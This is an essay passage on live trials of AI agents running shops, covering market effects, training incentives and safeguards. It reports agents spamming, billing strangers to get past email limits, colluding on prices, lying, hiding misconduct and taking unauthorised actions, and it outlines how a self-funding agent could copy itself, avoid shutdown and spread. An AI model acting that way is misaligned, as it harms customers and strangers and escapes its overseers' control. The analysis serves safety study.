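Andon Labs hired Luna's staff itself, which avoided some uncertainty about employment. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that AI agents running real businesses have passed government labor inspections. An inspector can check contracts and working hours, but would find it harder to tell why an agent had rejected an applicant.

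### Many agents acting alike

One badly behaved agent running a shop has little effect on a market, but thousands of them could have a large effect. The newsletter The Next New Thing profiled Polsia, a platform whose agents had built 1,682 companies and sent cold emails to promote them. If each company sent as many emails as the average agent in the seven-model trial, together they would send about 224,000 a day.

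Similar agents may also have the same ideas. Qwen and Grok come from different companies, but both thought of using invoices to get around an email limit. If 100 agents had found the same list of job seekers and each had emailed them as often as Grok did, each person would have received about 300 emails a day. People would soon stop posting their addresses, and employers would lose a useful way to find candidates.

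The agreement to charge at least $2.15 collapsed because GPT-5.6 Sol undercut it by a cent. Price-fixing could also be more stable among copies of a single model, since each could expect the others to reason as it did. This is speculative, but researchers could test it by filling a simulated street with copies of one model.

A live trial of a few businesses poses almost no danger to a whole market, but it is also too small to show what would happen to one. Simulations with many agents are more useful for studying market-wide effects.

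### Training models to make money

A famous business test would give AI companies a reason to train models for it. A developer could have a model run thousands of simulated shops and reinforce whatever it did in the most profitable runs. If the bank balance were the only measure, this training would reward lying to get a cheaper soda. Andon Labs believes that models misbehave when their training rewards it, and then rationalize their behavior.

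The evidence on whether dishonesty pays is mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but performed worse. Opus 5.5, which refused to collude, made less money than Opus 5. But GPT-6 Astra made more than any of them and did not lie, so a model can score well honestly. Training that rewards only profit would not necessarily produce a model that does.

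Subtracting fines for misconduct from the score would help only when testers detected the misconduct, and it might teach models to hide it. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided the kinds of wrongdoing that are easiest to detect, though it warns against drawing strong conclusions from one evaluation.

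Business tests also reward agents for working without supervision. An agent that stops to ask whether an invoice is acceptable takes longer than one that just sends it. A developer who trains for speed and profit could end up with a model that rarely asks, which is risky if the model has access to a bank account.

### Earning ability as a warning sign

Anthropic saw its office shop as a test of "AI's ability to manage and acquire economic resources". Safety evaluators look for the same ability because it could make a model harder to control. They worry that a model could leave its developer's computers and keep running on rented ones. To do so, it would have to copy itself, avoid being shut down and pay its bills. A profitable online business would pay them, and honest income would attract less attention than stolen money.

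The danger depends mostly on whether an agent earns more than it costs to run. In the seven-model trial, computing cost Bottleneck Labs about $133 per agent per day. If an agent with $1,000 in savings earns 10% less than its computing cost, after paying its other expenses, it loses about $13 a day and runs out of money in 75 days. If it earns 10% more, it saves another $1,000 in the same time, which it could use to start a second agent. The two agents could then start two more. A modest improvement in business skill could therefore turn a system that always runs out of money into one that can spread.

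The $1 million target in Suleyman's modern Turing test is far above this level. At $133 a day, it would pay for about 20 agents for a year. Passing the test would be strong evidence of business ability, but it would also show that an important limit on uncontrolled AI no longer held.

No live trial has shown an agent close to supporting itself without help. Earning a profit would make an agent dangerous only if it could also move money and copies of itself out of its testers' reach. The profit alone would not be dangerous if it stayed in an account the testers controlled.

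### The case for live trials

Supporters argue that companies will put agents in charge of businesses anyway, so it is better to discover the agents' faults in a few small shops first. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other co-founder, told Good Morning America that the goal is to learn how models behave in situations "that we think will happen a lot in the future". Polsia's 1,682 companies suggest that some of this is already happening.

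Live trials also reveal things that simulations miss. A model that recognizes a simulation as a test, as 新智元 reported Claude Fable 5.2 did, may not behave as it usually would. Luna's silence toward job applicants came up because it was hiring real people. According to PYMNTS, Andon Labs saw this as the kind of behavior it needed to catch and guard against.

Small trials usually find common faults but miss rare ones. If a model does something harmful in one business out of ten, a trial of 15 businesses has a 79% chance of revealing it. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is only 1.5%, but the fault would probably occur at least once on a platform with 1,682 companies. A clean trial is therefore a reason to expand gradually rather than all at once.

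The argument is weaker for the seven-model trial. Bottleneck Labs already knew from its first experiment that an agent under pressure might send spam. It could have learned much the same about the other models by holding their messages in an outbox instead of sending them, since Qwen's decision to bill strangers was visible before any of them opened an invoice.

### What the safeguards cost

Testers have tried several ways to limit the harm, most of which make the trial less like an ordinary business:

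| Safeguard | What it fails to prevent | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Harm that costs the agent little, such as spam | Rules out businesses that need a lot of stock |
| Ban on contacting strangers | Misleading ads and promises | Removes a common way of finding customers |
| Easy refunds | Harm to people who aren't customers | Small, since many shops offer them |
| Disclosure that an AI is in charge | Harm to people who have no choice about dealing with it | Attracts curious customers and pranksters |
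| Staff employed by the lab | Intrusive or incompetent management | Frees the agent from an employer's risks |
| Power to halt the agent | Anything it does before somebody notices | Small, unless people use it often |

A spending cap protects the tester much better than it protects anyone else. Qwen started with $300 and billed strangers for 41 times that amount. Agents also need limits on emails, invoices and contracts. These limits should apply to all channels combined, because Qwen and Grok moved from one channel to another.

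The ban on contacting strangers seems justified, even though it makes success depend heavily on advertising. Plenty of real shops find customers through advertising, and an agent that can only succeed by sending spam hasn't shown much business ability.

Disclosing that a machine is involved is harder to reconcile with a fair test. Employers in a version of Ben Mann's hiring test could agree in advance that some contractors may be machines. People who walk into a shop can't consent in advance, so the shop should at least post a sign on the door.

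The power to halt a test works best when somebody is watching before harm occurs. Reading all 2,797 emails in the seven-model trial at 30 seconds each would have taken about 23 hours, which is affordable compared with $2,800 of computing. The reader should block only harmful or illegal messages, since blocking bad business ideas would improve the agent's results. Few customers would notice if this delayed messages by an hour. Reading every message would become impractical with thousands of agents, but by then small trials should have shown which messages need checking.

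### When a live test becomes too dangerous

There is no agreed level of ability at which live business tests should stop. A reasonable rule would allow these tests only while the testers can catch harmful actions before they take effect, compensate anyone who suffers a loss, and be confident that switching the agent off will end its activity. The last condition depends on how capable the model is.

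Once an agent can cover its own computing costs, testers should stop it from renting computers and keep its earnings in an account it can't spend from without approval. If the agent might be able to get around those controls, a live test is no longer acceptable. Testers would have to measure its business skills in a sealed simulation, even though the results would be less realistic.

The strongest models may reach the second limit before the first. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing in Make Me a Million-Bench, but it broke into the Zero Energy test network every time. Nobody was defending that network, but it is already hard to justify giving such a model an unlocked computer, a bank account and little supervision. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents in a UK safety evaluation took unauthorized actions online.

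Morris and colleagues advise testing dangerous abilities in a sandbox, which would rule out many live trials if earning money counts as a dangerous ability. Andon Labs has moved from vending machines to a shop and a café, and seems to treat better agents as a reason for more ambitious trials. Petersson told Fortune that the office vending machine had done so well after six months that it was becoming "a bit boring".

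A stricter view is that experimenting on people without their consent is unacceptable, however capable the AI is. This is persuasive for spam and false invoices, which testers can prevent with little effort, but less so for a clearly labeled shop that gives refunds, because customers can see what they are dealing with and go elsewhere.
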